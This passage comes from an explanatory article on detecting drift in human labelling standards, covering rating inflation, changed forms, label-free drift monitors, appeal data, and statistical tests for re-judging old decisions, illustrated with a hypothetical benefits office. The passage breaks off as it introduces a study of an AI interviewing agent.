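Refitting the tool to newer data, a common remedy for stale training data, didn't help. When the researchers recalculated the points from the 2015–16 cases, a past prison sentence fell from 10 points to 1 and a pending case from 13 to 2, but the AUC for any failure was 0.59 with either set of points. A revised tool included a question about earlier missed hearings, which the original lacked. It reached 0.65 in a 2018–19 pilot and outperformed the old version there. The original tool's main weakness was probably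 its choice of questions, so poor performance doesn't necessarily mean that a system's labels are out of date.

### New staff, same instructions

Staff turnover can change an office's standard even if nobody edits the instructions, as in the earlier example of the retiring caseworkers. Instructions never cover every case, and newcomers may decide the rest differently.

Tseng and colleagues describe several ways that the organisation of labelling work can change the labels. Outside contractors who work on a project for a long time may write their own detailed notes and use them to train new annotators. These notes then shape the labels alongside the official instructions, so the guide requires project managers to check them for accuracy and consistency. Annotators of similar experience who consult each other instead of the manager may spread a shared misunderstanding. A fee per item can encourage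 people to work faster, while a flat rate tied to quality targets may encourage more care. A company that moves its labelling from employees to contractors on piece rates may therefore change its labels in several ways at once.

Turnover also affects how much checking a project needs. The guide suggests that online crowd workers may need heavy checking throughout a project because so many leave and are replaced. Managers can check contractors and employees less often once their work has proved reliable. That makes sense for catching careless work, but it makes checks rarest in stable teams, where a private convention has the most time to develop.

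One common check uses "gold" tasks, items with known answers that managers hide among the ordinary work. Tseng and colleagues recommend making at least 5% of items gold tasks and adding new ones regularly, so that annotators keep meeting unfamiliar items. Another reason to revise the collection is that the known answers are themselves reference labels and can go out of date.

Suppose an annotator's work includes 100 gold tasks, which are claims with a recorded correct answer, and a new rule reverses the correct answer to 8 of them. If nobody updates the recorded answers, an annotator who follows the new rule perfectly will score 92%, while a colleague unaware of it can score 100%. A manager who retrains or dismisses the lower scorer will push the team back to the old standard. The eight mismatches are more useful as a warning that the recorded answers are out of date, because a changed rule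 makes well-informed annotators miss the same eight tasks, whereas careless mistakes are spread over many tasks and differ between annotators.

The guide gives managers' advice and doesn't measure how much labels change when a team changes. It concludes that every labelling project needs some budget to keep monitoring indefinitely, including new labels to catch slow changes in the data.

### A standard that loosens without a decision

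Online marketplaces ask customers to rate the people they hire, then use the ratings to recommend workers to other customers. In one large online labour market, the share of ratings at the five-star maximum rose from 32% to 85% in six years. Five stars initially placed a worker in roughly the top third, but by the end of that period it distinguished her from only about one worker in seven.

Scores may have risen because the work improved. In *Reputation in the Long-Run*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017) tried to separate better work from easier grading. Scores alone can't do this, so they also estimated customer satisfaction from the sentiment of the written reviews that accompany the scores.

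An analyst can train a model on reviews from the early years to predict a customer's score from the words of the review. Applied to later reviews, the model estimates the score that customers who wrote such words would have given under the early standard. Suppose the average score rises from 4.0 to 4.8, but the average score predicted from the text rises only from 4.0 to 4.5. Greater satisfaction then explains 0.5 of the rise. The other 0.3, or 38% of the total, came from customers giving higher scores for work they described in the same terms.

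Filippas and colleagues attribute at least 35–45% of the rise in ratings to lower standards. The figure is a minimum because written praise can inflate too. If customers who once wrote "good" now write "excellent" for the same work, the model will count some of the easier grading as higher satisfaction. The method could also overstate the decline in standards if customers started to write shorter or blander reviews while becoming happier with the work.

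One explanation for rising ratings is that giving a bad rating causes trouble for the customer, for example when the worker complains, and that what counts as bad depends on what everyone else gives. If most workers have five stars, future customers will read four stars as a warning. A customer who thought the work was decent, and would once have given four, now gives five to avoid harming the worker or starting an argument. This raises the average again, so that even 4.5 begins to look bad, though customers' opinions of what good work is need not have changed.

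The researchers tested this account using a change to the marketplace's feedback system. Customers had been giving candid feedback under a new system that kept their answers private. When the marketplace suddenly made this feedback public, the scores began to inflate. This is stronger evidence than the long-run trend, because there was no reason for the quality of the work to change just when the scores became visible. *Reputation Inflation* (2022), the published version of the study, found that average ratings had grown substantially more positive in five online marketplaces. It fully separated the effect of easier grading from other causes in only one of them, so the share that easier grading explains may differ elsewhere.

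A system that pools ratings from all years will treat a four-star score from the start of the period, when it was ordinary, as equal to one from the end, when it was a complaint. It will tend to rank recent workers above earlier ones who were just as good. Comparing each score with others from the same month would remove that bias, but it would also hide any real improvement over time.

### A changed form

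Ratings can also jump suddenly. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009), the computer scientist Yehuda Koren analysed about 100 million film ratings that Netflix customers gave between 1999 and 2005. Early in 2004 the average rose abruptly from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Koren considered several explanations, including changes to the site's interface and better recommendations that led people to films they liked more. If Netflix had changed how it asked for ratings, a three-star rating from 2003 would need adjusting before anyone compared it with one from 2005, but if customers were watching films that suited them better, the old ratings would need no adjustment. An abrupt jump suggests that the company changed something that week, and a record of changes to the site would narrow down the cause faster than any analysis of the ratings.

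As with the invented dress codes and meal policies described earlier, labels from before and after a change in record-keeping aren't directly comparable. In the Colorado study, Terranova and Ward counted new arrests from criminal history records for the 2015–16 cases and from court filings for the pilot. They considered the filings more reliable because criminal history records are more likely to count several arrests for a single charge. The share of people with a new arrest was 29% in the 2015–16 group and 20% in the pilot. Some of this difference may be real, as the groups came from different years, but nobody could tell how much without applying the same definition to both.

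Organisations often do not tell the people who train their systems about these changes. The team that redesigns a form may think of it as a layout improvement and not know that a system is trained on the answers. A dated log of every change to forms, definitions and data sources would help trainers trace many otherwise unexplained shifts in the labels to their causes.

### Systems that read the rule

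If a rule exists in writing, a system can read it instead of learning it from old decisions. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models that anyone can download and run. An operator gives the model a written policy and an item to judge. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then returns a verdict and that reasoning. OpenAI trained the models to apply policies in general, so when a rule changes, the operator can edit the text instead of first collecting thousands of new labels. The next decision will use the new version. Keeping dated versions of the policy also lets the operator judge an old case by the rule in force at the time.

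Accuracy is the main difficulty. OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting a response as correct only if it matched the reference answer on every policy. The larger model got 46.3% of items right, slightly more than the 43.2% for GPT-5, a much larger general-purpose model, in its reasoning mode. This scoring is strict, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. Even so, the result is far from a guarantee that the system will apply a policy as intended. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels for a particular risk can still perform better, and that the new models take more time and computing power.

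The test also depends on human judgements, because people decided the reference answers. After a policy change, someone has to revise those answers as well, or the system that follows the new policy most faithfully will appear to make the most mistakes.

A system that reads the policy can still miss changes that never reach the text. Suppose the benefits office's manual says that caseworkers may accept a late claim if the claimant has a "reasonable excuse". In 2024 they accept 40% of late claims. By 2026, after a series of postal strikes and several lost appeals, they accept 60% of similar claims under the same wording. A system that reads the manual and still accepts 40% will now disagree with the caseworkers on at least 20 of every 100 late claims. Replacing the system's language model could also cause a shift, since the new model may apply "reasonable" differently even though the office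 and its manual have stayed the same.

The office could add the new practice to the manual, for instance by listing postal strikes as an accepted excuse. It would first have to notice that its caseworkers were judging cases differently, and then decide whether the system should follow them. Until the office updates the manual, checking the system only against the manual will not reveal that caseworkers now apply a different standard.

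## Can the change be detected without asking people again?

Asking caseworkers to judge more claims costs money, while the office already has each day's claims and the system's scores for them at no extra cost. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, estimated that labelling just 0.5% of the 500 million tweets then posted each day would cost $50,000 a day and occupy 350 crowd workers. Monitoring needs fewer labels than that, because the number needed to detect a change depends on the size of the change rather than on the number of tweets. Still, the expense explains why many monitoring tools use no new human judgements. These *label-free monitors* can detect a change in the claims, but they can't detect a change in the caseworkers' standard alone, however much data they have.

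### Why the cases alone are not enough

A label-free monitor takes a batch of claims, computes a number T from them, and raises an alarm if T exceeds a threshold c. T could be the average income in the files, the share of claims the system approves, or something far more complex. T can also use the system's scores, because the system always gives the same file the same score until it is retrained.

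The probability of an alarm is the total probability of all the batches that would trigger one:

P(alarm) = sum of P(batch) over all batches with T(batch) > c

The right-hand side depends only on how likely each batch of claims is, not on the judgement standard, P(Y|X). If the same kinds of claims keep arriving with the same probabilities, the chance of an alarm stays the same when caseworkers change their standard. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 5% of months before the change will also raise an alarm in 5% of months after it, so an alarm is no evidence that the standard has changed.

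In the earlier example, caseworkers became more lenient with simple claims and stricter with complex ones, while the mix of claims stayed the same. The system still approves as many claims as before, with the same confidence. The incomes and missing documents in the files also look the same, so charts of the inputs show no change.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026), a study of systems that rank shares for investors, extends the limit to cases where the inputs change somewhat. Here δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. For example, if complex claims rise from 20% to 50% and nothing else changes, δ for a single claim is 0.3. No monitor that uses inputs alone can tell old from new with a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on old and new data) above (1 + δ)/2. The ceiling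 is 65% for that single claim and rises with larger batches, because δ for a whole batch is larger. If δ is zero, the ceiling is 50% for a batch of any size, which is no better than guessing, so even a complete reversal of the standard would go undetected.

The argument covers only information in the cases. The office can still get a warning from the dated change log recommended earlier, because the log comes from outside the cases.

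### What label-free monitors measure

Many lenders use the *population stability index* (PSI), which sorts cases into groups and compares each group's share now with its share in the training data:

PSI = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If simple claims fall from 80% to 50% and complex claims rise from 20% to 50%, the index is (−0.3 × −0.47) + (0.3 × 0.92) = 0.42. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, cites 0.2 as the usual threshold for an alarm. Applied to the four situations from the first section, the index gives these results:

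| Situation | PSI | Decisions per 1,000 that the changed standard makes wrong (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0 |
| Only the case mix changes | 0.42 | 0 |
| Only the standard changes | 0 | 80 |
| Both change | 0.42 | 120 |

In the last row, caseworkers approve 98% of the 500 simple claims instead of 90%, and 66% of the 500 complex claims instead of 50%, so the system gets at least 40 + 80 = 120 decisions wrong. The index raises an alarm even when caseworkers have changed nothing, and it stays at zero when the system gets at least 80 decisions wrong. When the case mix changes, the index has the same value whether or not the caseworkers' standard has changed too.

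Other distances don't require sorting cases into groups. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of one feature, such as income. Some distances compare many features at once, but they can take too long to compute on very large datasets. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, save time by splitting the data into batches. They measure how far each batch lies from the training data, then test whether the distances for new batches differ on average from those for older ones. They state that without labels they can detect a change in the inputs, whether or not the relationship between inputs and labels, P(Y|X), also changes, but they can't detect a change in that relationship alone.

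A large dataset also makes trivial differences statistically significant. Solozobov cites a supply-chain project in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant and none of the differences mattered in practice.

A change in the inputs is evidence about the standard only if the two tend to change together. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) identifies this as an assumption behind label-free detection in general. If the benefits office announces that it now requires payslips, claimants will start to attach them, and the files will look different within weeks. But if caseworkers become stricter about excuses for late filing without telling anyone, claimants have no reason to write different excuses, at least until word of the refusals spreads.

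A second kind of monitor is a classifier that the office trains to predict whether a claim is old or new, then tests on claims held back from training. With equal numbers of old and new claims, an accuracy of 50% means the model found no difference. This method can detect unusual combinations of features that separate comparisons of income or age would miss. The office can also examine which features the model relied on. Relying on payslips would suggest that a rule had changed, but relying on the claimant's age probably wouldn't.

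Sethi and Kantardzic instead monitor the system's uncertainty by counting the cases that fall close to the boundary between two decisions. If 10% of claims normally receive an approval score between 40% and 60%, and the share rises to 18%, their method signals a possible change. It ignores changes in features that don't affect the system's decisions, so it raises fewer false alarms than a method that monitors every input. They tested it on six datasets with artificial drift and four from cybersecurity, and report that it performed about as well as a detector with access to every label.

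They describe the method as a way to track P(Y|X) indirectly, but this works only if the change also moves more cases into the region where the system is uncertain. That is plausible in cybersecurity, where attackers who change tactics often send different traffic. It may not be true of benefit claims. If the system gives claims supported only by an employer's letter a 97% approval score, it will keep doing so after caseworkers stop accepting such letters, and a system that refers only uncertain cases to a person will never refer these claims.

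The fourth kind of monitor compares two or more models trained in different ways on the old decisions. If they used to disagree on 4% of claims and now disagree on 9%, many of the new claims are probably unlike those in the training data. Solozobov considers such disagreement the most promising label-free signal of an attack that leaves the input distribution unchanged, but notes that nobody has yet validated it at scale for this purpose. Sanderink's proof counts against the suggestion because, if neither model has changed, their rate of disagreement is a number computed from the cases, like any other T. Disagreement is evidence about the standard if one of the models has learned from recent human decisions, but that evidence comes from the new labels.

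### What happened in tests

Solozobov tested four monitors on 1.37 million loans from the American company Lending Club, made between 2008 and 2018. A simple model learned from the 2008 loans to predict which borrowers would default, and the monitors compared each later year with 2008. Two of them calculated the PSI, one for the features of the loans and one for the model's scores. The other two tracked how certain the model was. Solozobov ran the test on the original data and on three altered versions, with these results for 2013:

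| Data for 2013 | PSI of features | PSI of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.890 | 1.029 |
| Random noise in three features | 1.944 | 1.211 |
| The same noise, and 20% of default labels flipped | 1.944 | 1.211 |
| Only the labels flipped (25%) | 1.890 | 1.029 |

Flipping only the labels did not change the readings of any of the four monitors in any year. This result was inevitable because the monitors don't use the labels, and Solozobov presents it as a check on the software. The labels record defaults, which are events rather than judgements, but the same argument would apply to caseworkers' decisions.

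The original data are more informative, because they show how such monitors behave on data nobody has tampered with. The PSI of the features exceeded 0.5 in every year from 2009, and from 2012 all four monitors were above their thresholds, so their alarms couldn't signal any further change. Solozobov argues that the raw values still distinguish the noisy data from the original, but a lender wouldn't have the unaltered copy of the same year's loans needed for that comparison. In 2013 the added noise raised the PSI of the features by 0.05, while ordinary changes since 2012 had raised it by 0.24. Most lenders would update their model more than once in ten years, so the alarm would probably be less persistent in practice.

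Sanderink ran a similar test with 10,000 small photographs and an image-recognition model. When the photographs were corrupted in 95 ways, eight measures that don't use labels, including average confidence and disagreement between two models, separated high-accuracy batches from low-accuracy ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98. When Sanderink instead left the photographs unchanged and randomly reassigned their correct labels in 95 ways, the model's errors varied enormously, but all eight measures had an AUC of exactly 0.5, which is no better than chance.

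Label-free detection succeeded in a study of wireless signals because the inputs and the correct answers changed together. In *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*, Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues (2025) took a model trained to recognise ten positions from the strength of Bluetooth signals and monitored 30 new batches of 16,290 measurements. In ten of these batches, 10% to 55% of the measurements came from positions absent from the model's training data.

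Their best detector on this task trains one neural network on the original labelled data. A second network first learns the general patterns in a new, unlabelled batch and is then trained on the same original data. The detector compares the two networks' performance, and a large gap suggests that the new batch has different patterns. It flagged nine of the ten batches with new positions and none of the other 20. The best established method flagged seven of the ten and raised three false alarms.

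A new position produces new signals. If these resemble the signals from a familiar position, the most likely answer for a given signal also changes. The benefits office would face a similar situation with its first claims from people who work through delivery apps, since both the files and the decisions they call for would be new. But the study included no batch in which only the correct answers had changed. The 20 batches without drift contained only familiar positions, so the lack of false alarms doesn't show how the detector would respond to a harmless change in the mix of cases.

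### Appeals, overrides and edits

When a claimant appeals, somebody judges the case again. A caseworker also makes a new judgement when she overrides the system or edits a letter it drafted. A complaint at first shows only what the claimant thinks, but it becomes evidence about the caseworkers' standard if one of them upholds it. The results of these reviews depend on P(Y|X), the probability of each judgement given the claim, so they can change even if the same kinds of claims keep arriving. Sanderink proves that any signal guaranteed to have some power to detect a change in the standard alone must use outcomes or judgements of some kind, though using them doesn't guarantee reliability.

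Even incomplete evidence can be useful if it arrives early. In Sanderink's study, the full test of a share ranking took 20 trading days. A check on returns after five days detected 10 of 21 breakdowns that followed no visible change in the inputs. A monitor based on the full test detected 5, at the same rate of false alarms. When both detected a breakdown, the early check did so a median of 25 trading days sooner. The first few appeal rulings after a change could serve as a similar early check for the benefits office.

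Appeals may cover only a small share of a system's decisions, as American health insurance shows. Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, an alternative to the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people, often decide in advance whether to pay for a treatment, and some use AI to review the requests. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers refused all or part of 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

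Insurers reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed, but only 11.5% of refusals were appealed, so this rate doesn't show what share of all refusals were wrong. The reversals amount to 9.3% of all refusals. If insurers also reconsidered the 88.5% that nobody appealed, the total share reversed could be anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%. The likelihood of an appeal also varied widely, from 1.6% of refusals at one large insurer to 19.9% at another.

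A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the reviewer applied a different standard. As KFF notes, the first request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. The reviewer then had more evidence and may have reached a different decision by the same standard. The benefits office should therefore record whether an appeal brought new evidence and count those cases separately.

Appeals reveal even less about outdated approvals. Insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full, and patients had no reason to appeal those decisions. If caseworkers at the benefits office stop accepting employers' letters, the system's outdated decisions will all be approvals, and the claimants who receive them won't complain.

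The appeal procedure also affects the figures. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, but only 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. In Medicare Advantage, an independent reviewer automatically examines every refusal that the insurer upholds. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look more closely at the first appeal. The 67% figure covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so the drop from 80.7% the previous year does not necessarily mean that insurers became stricter.

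Overrides can miss a change for different reasons. If the office sends caseworkers only the claims on which the system has low confidence, they can't override its high-confidence decisions. A caseworker who knows the system's answer before she reads the file may also go along with it, so a low override rate doesn't prove that she agrees. Solozobov lists the volume of manual reviews as another possible signal. But if the system chooses which claims to send for review, that volume depends only on the claims. Information about the caseworkers' standard comes from their decisions on those claims.

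Edits can show both that a preference has changed and how. If caseworkers delete the list of regulations from 5% of the system's draft letters in January and from 40% in June, they have probably come to prefer shorter letters. Unedited letters are harder to interpret, because caseworkers may have liked them or been short of time.

Changes in who appeals can also look like a change in the standard. Suppose the system has refused 1,000 claims, and caseworkers would now approve 200 of them. Claimants with a good case are more likely to appeal.

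| Situation | Refusals that caseworkers would reverse | Appeals from those claimants | Appeals from the others | Share of appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 60 (30%) | 40 (5%) | 60% |
| Caseworkers become more lenient | 300 | 90 (30%) | 35 (5%) | 72% |
| An advice centre helps more people with good cases to appeal | 200 | 90 (45%) | 40 (5%) | 69% |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart because the number of appeals and their success rate are nearly the same in both. The office can distinguish them by asking caseworkers to reconsider 200 refusals chosen at random, whether or not the claimant appealed. The caseworkers would reverse about 60 if they had become more lenient and about 40 if only the appeals had changed. Claimants have no reason to appeal approvals, so the office could check those with a random sample too.

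## What does judging old cases again reveal?

The benefits office can also look for a changed standard by having today's caseworkers judge old claims again. The files are the same, so a change in the mix of claims can't explain any difference between the old and new decisions. Any difference must come from ordinary inconsistency, a change in the standard, P(Y|X), or both.

Testing organisations already re-score old exam answers. When they reuse an essay question a year or two later, they need to know whether an essay that earned a 4 the first time would still earn a 4. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes the usual check, called *trend scoring*. Current raters score a selection of the earlier answers, and analysts compare each new score with the old one. If the standard has changed too much, the organisation may have to treat the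 two uses as different questions, or drop the question from the second exam. For decisions other than exam scores, *re-judging* is a more natural name for the procedure.

### Counting reversals in each direction

Suppose the office draws 400 claims at random from those its caseworkers decided in 2024, hides the old decisions and divides the files among today's caseworkers. In earlier repeats, caseworkers reversed 10% of decisions even when the standard stayed the same, so the office expects about 40 reversals, and it finds 44.

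| | Approved now | Refused now |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in 2024 | 294 | 34 |
| Refused in 2024 | 10 | 62 |

The old and new decisions agree on 89% of the claims, close to the usual 90%. But 34 of the 44 reversals went from approval to refusal, a shift that the agreement rate alone would not reveal.

An unchanged standard, as in the earlier example of one caseworker's repeats, produces about as many reversals in one direction as in the other. The *McNemar test*, a standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, measures how far the reversals depart from an even split:

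statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of approvals that became refusals, and c is the number of refusals that became approvals. The 356 unchanged decisions don't enter the formula. The office gets 24² / 44 = 13.1. If the standard had not changed, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and reach 13.1 about three times in 10,000, so the caseworkers have almost certainly become stricter. Approvals among these 400 claims fell from 82% to 76%, and a 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 3 to 9 percentage points.

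Detecting a smaller change requires re-judging many more claims. If approvals had fallen by only 2 points, the office would expect about 24 reversals in one direction and 16 in the other, which gives a statistic of 1.6. To reach a statistic of 6.4, it would have to re-judge about 1,600 claims, with 96 reversals expected in one direction and 64 in the other.

The test can also miss large changes that cancel each other out. In the first section's example, caseworkers approved 40 more simple claims and 40 fewer complex ones out of every 1,000, so reversals in one direction would equal those in the other. Testing simple and complex claims separately would reveal both changes.

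Many judgements have more than two possible outcomes. Stuart's test, from 1955, compares how often each grade occurs in the old and new judgements:

Q = d′V⁻¹d

The vector d holds the changes in the share of each grade, leaving one grade out because the changes add up to zero. V describes how much those changes would vary by chance. With two outcomes, Q equals the McNemar statistic. Suppose the office can also approve claims in part, and it re-judges 400 claims with these reversals:

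| Change | Claims | Opposite change | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full to partial approval | 30 | Partial to full approval | 12 |
| Partial approval to refusal | 14 | Refusal to partial approval | 6 |
| Full approval to refusal | 4 | Refusal to full approval | 2 |

The second round of judging produced 20 fewer full approvals than the first, 10 more partial approvals and 10 more refusals. The test statistic Q is 10.6, well above the 5% significance threshold of 5.99 for three grades.

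A statistically clear change can still be too small to matter. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, the scoring company Measurement Inc.'s summary of a study published in 2019, reports that essay raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The company estimated that together these shifts changed a student's result by less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. An exam total combines many scores, so small shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. But a benefit claim gets a single decision, and a fall of 6 percentage points in the approval rate means 60 more people in every 1,000 are refused.

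### A false alarm caused by sampling

If the office re-judges equal numbers of old approvals and refusals and applies the McNemar test as before, it can find a change that never happened. It might choose equal numbers because a random sample of 400 contains only about 80 refusals.

Suppose 80% of claims deserve approval by the office's standard, which has not changed, and each judgement, old or new, has a 5% chance of being wrong. Out of 1,000 old claims, caseworkers approved 770, including 10 they should have refused, and refused 230, including 40 they should have approved. Mistakes make up about 1% of the approvals but 17% of the refusals, and when caseworkers judge the claims again, they correct most of these mistakes.

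| Old decision | Claims re-judged | Chance of reversal | Expected reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 200 | 6.2% | 12 |
| Refused | 200 | 20.7% | 41 |

The statistic is (41 − 12)² / 53 = 15.9, which appears to be strong evidence that caseworkers have become more lenient. A larger sample makes the error worse, because with 2,000 claims of each kind the statistic would be about ten times as large.

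The office can correct the imbalance by weighting the claims to restore the original shares of 77% approvals and 23% refusals. Each re-judged approval counts as 0.77 / 0.50 = 1.54 claims, and each refusal as 0.23 / 0.50 = 0.46. The expected reversals are then 19 in each direction, so the apparent leniency disappears.

Weighting removes the bias, but the usual test may still be unreliable. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) found in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that weighting corrects the expected values of the exact agreement rate and the t-statistic, which compares average scores. However, these statistics may not vary by chance as the standard formulas assume. Suppose the office re-judges only 50 approvals and 350 refusals, so that each approval counts as 6.2 claims. The expected reversals are still 19 in each direction, but a single chance reversal among the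 approvals adds 6.2 to one side. The ordinary McNemar test applied to these weighted counts would raise a false alarm roughly a quarter of the time, rather than 5%.

Donoghue and colleagues note that the same problem arises whenever one group of raters or a computer scores a set of papers and another then checks a selection. So an office that checks its automated system by having caseworkers judge 200 of its approvals and 200 of its refusals again should not compare the raw numbers of reversals either.

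### Which statistics survive

Reporting agreement instead of the direction of reversals doesn't avoid the problem. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) examines Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance in the same way as the model stability measure in the kidney study. In the paper's example, raters score answers 1 or 0. On two occasions, a second rater repeats 90% of the 1s and 60% of the 0s, so the scoring has not changed between them and only the mix of answers selected for re-scoring differs.

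| Share of selected answers first scored 1 | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in the original scoring | 84% | 0.50 | 13.5 |
| 90% | 87% | 0.41 | 13.5 |
| 70% | 81% | 0.525 | 13.5 |

Agreement is higher in the second row than in the first, but kappa is lower, even though the raters behave identically. McClellan and colleagues warn that such a fall in kappa could lead an organisation to retrain its raters or re-score papers for no reason. Weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, has the same weakness.

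The odds ratio stays constant. It is the odds that an answer first scored 1 is scored 1 again (90 to 10), divided by the odds that an answer first scored 0 is scored 1 the second time (40 to 60). But McClellan and colleagues point out that it measures association rather than agreement, and that a single empty cell in the table can make it misleading.

The odds ratio isn't affected by uneven sampling, but it also stays the same when raters become uniformly stricter. This is a more serious drawback for an office that wants to detect a changed standard. If the odds of a 1 halve, both for answers first scored 1 and for those first scored 0, raters now repeat only 82% of the old 1s and give a 1 to 25% of the old 0s, down from 40%. The odds ratio is still 13.5.

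Donoghue and Sgammato recommend comparing today's reversals with those from the original scoring, which is possible only if a second rater scored some of the same answers then. Suppose that in 2024 the office had a second caseworker independently judge 200 approvals and 200 refusals, and that today's caseworkers judge another 200 of each from that year.

| Decision in 2024 | Reversed by a second caseworker in 2024 | Reversed by today's caseworkers |
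|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12 of 200 (6%) | 28 of 200 (14%) |
| Refused | 41 of 200 (20.5%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |

Today's caseworkers are stricter than their colleagues were in 2024. They refuse 8 points more of the old approvals and approve 8.5 points fewer of the old refusals. If the office looked only at today's reversals, it would conclude that nothing had changed, because the McNemar statistic would be 4² / 52 = 0.3. Uneven sampling can therefore hide a real change as well as create a false one.

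The office can combine the two differences by weighting them by the original shares of approvals and refusals. This gives a fall of 0.77 × 8 + 0.23 × 8.5 = 8.1 points in the approval rate for claims like those of 2024. The fall is 3.3 times its standard error, and 2 times would be enough for significance at the 5% level.

Donoghue and Sgammato tested this approach in a simulation with 78,750 combinations of conditions, each repeated 1,000 times. They varied the number of grades, the number of answers, the change in standard, and whether the sample was balanced, proportional to the original scores, or an even mix of the two. Ordinary paired tests, including Stuart's, worked well with proportional samples but raised far too many false alarms with balanced samples and generally too many with mixed ones. Tests that took each original grade separately and compared its new scores with its earlier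 second scores raised false alarms about 2% of the time on average, whatever the sampling. The best of these tests, which weights the grades by their original frequency as in the example above, detected real changes 79% of the time on average.

The tests were much worse at detecting changes in small samples, especially when the changes were small. The simulation also used artificial scores with evenly spaced grades, so the tests might perform differently with real raters. Still, the advice for the benefits office is fairly clear. If nobody judged the 2024 claims twice at the time, the office should draw a random sample and use the McNemar test. If it has second judgements from 2024, it can select as many refusals as it wants.

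Extra cases of a rare kind can help analysts find out what raters are doing wrong. A random sample might contain only two or three of the highest-scoring essays, too few to diagnose a problem. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large American testing programme, uses a mixed design partly to get enough answers with unusual scores.

### A frozen model as a yardstick

Judging old cases again takes caseworkers' time and settles no new claims. A quicker method is to compare their current decisions with those of an old model that nobody has retrained. The model always gives the same file the same score, so it can serve as a fixed baseline.

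Suppose that in 2024 caseworkers and the model each approved 82% of a random sample of claims. In 2026, the model approves 76% of a new random sample and caseworkers approve 68%. The model hasn't changed, so its approval rate fell by 6 points because the claims changed. The caseworkers' rate is now 8 points below the model's, which suggests that they have become stricter. Cases alone cannot reveal a changed standard, as proved earlier, but this method also uses caseworkers' new decisions.

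ETS applied the idea to e-rater, software that scores essays from features such as organisation, grammar and word length. In the GRE writing test, which had one task on an issue and one on an argument, ETS used e-rater's score to check a human rater's score. *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score* (Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer, 2014) compared about 356,000 essays written between October 2008 and June 2009 with results from the study that preceded the software's introduction.

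| | Issue task, before | Issue task, 2008–09 | Argument task, before | Argument task, 2008–09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement with human raters | 59% | 57% | 53% | 52% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Gap between average scores, in standard deviations | −0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 | 0.21 |

Agreement fell by only a point or two while the gap between the averages grew to about a fifth of a standard deviation. As in the example of the 400 claims, the shift was clear from its direction but barely showed in the level of agreement.

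The raters might have become stricter, but the essays had changed too. On the issue task, they differed noticeably from the earlier essays in word count, average word length and mechanics score. A model that gives too much credit for long words would score essays with longer words too high, even if human raters had kept the same standard. The benefits office would face this problem if, say, its old model approved too many claims from people with several employers, and more of them began to apply.

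ETS therefore checked the result with trend scoring. In 2009 its raters rescored 500 essays from 2006–07 for each of six questions, without knowing the earlier scores. The new scores averaged about 0.23 lower. Trapani and colleagues concluded that human scoring had changed, and that tracking the gap between human and automated scores is a useful first step in monitoring. The chapter does not give the unit of the 0.23, so its closeness to the gap of 0.20 standard deviations may be partly a coincidence, but the direction of the change supports their conclusion.

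An office could use the two methods in the same order, watching the gap continuously and re-judging old claims when it widens. It would need to keep an unchanged copy of the old model, because retraining the model on stricter caseworkers' decisions would make it stricter too and close the gap, even though the standard had moved. The caseworkers' decisions also have to come from a random sample of current claims. If caseworkers see only the claims that are difficult for the system, the gap applies only to those claims.

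The study of inflated marketplace ratings used a similar comparison, with a model trained on early reviews instead of e-rater. Wang and von Davier (2014), in *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters*, recommend monitoring both human and automated scores over time, because much was still unknown about how automated scoring performs. If an organisation updates its software, or changes the form that supplies the software's data, the gap between human and automated scores can widen even if the raters haven't changed.

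### When all the reviewers shift together

Organisations often have several people review work from the same period, then compare their judgements to find out who is strict and who is lenient. This is useful, but it can't reveal a change that all the reviewers share. A working paper from October 2026 illustrates both points. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, checking for faults such as slow replies, interruptions and frozen video.

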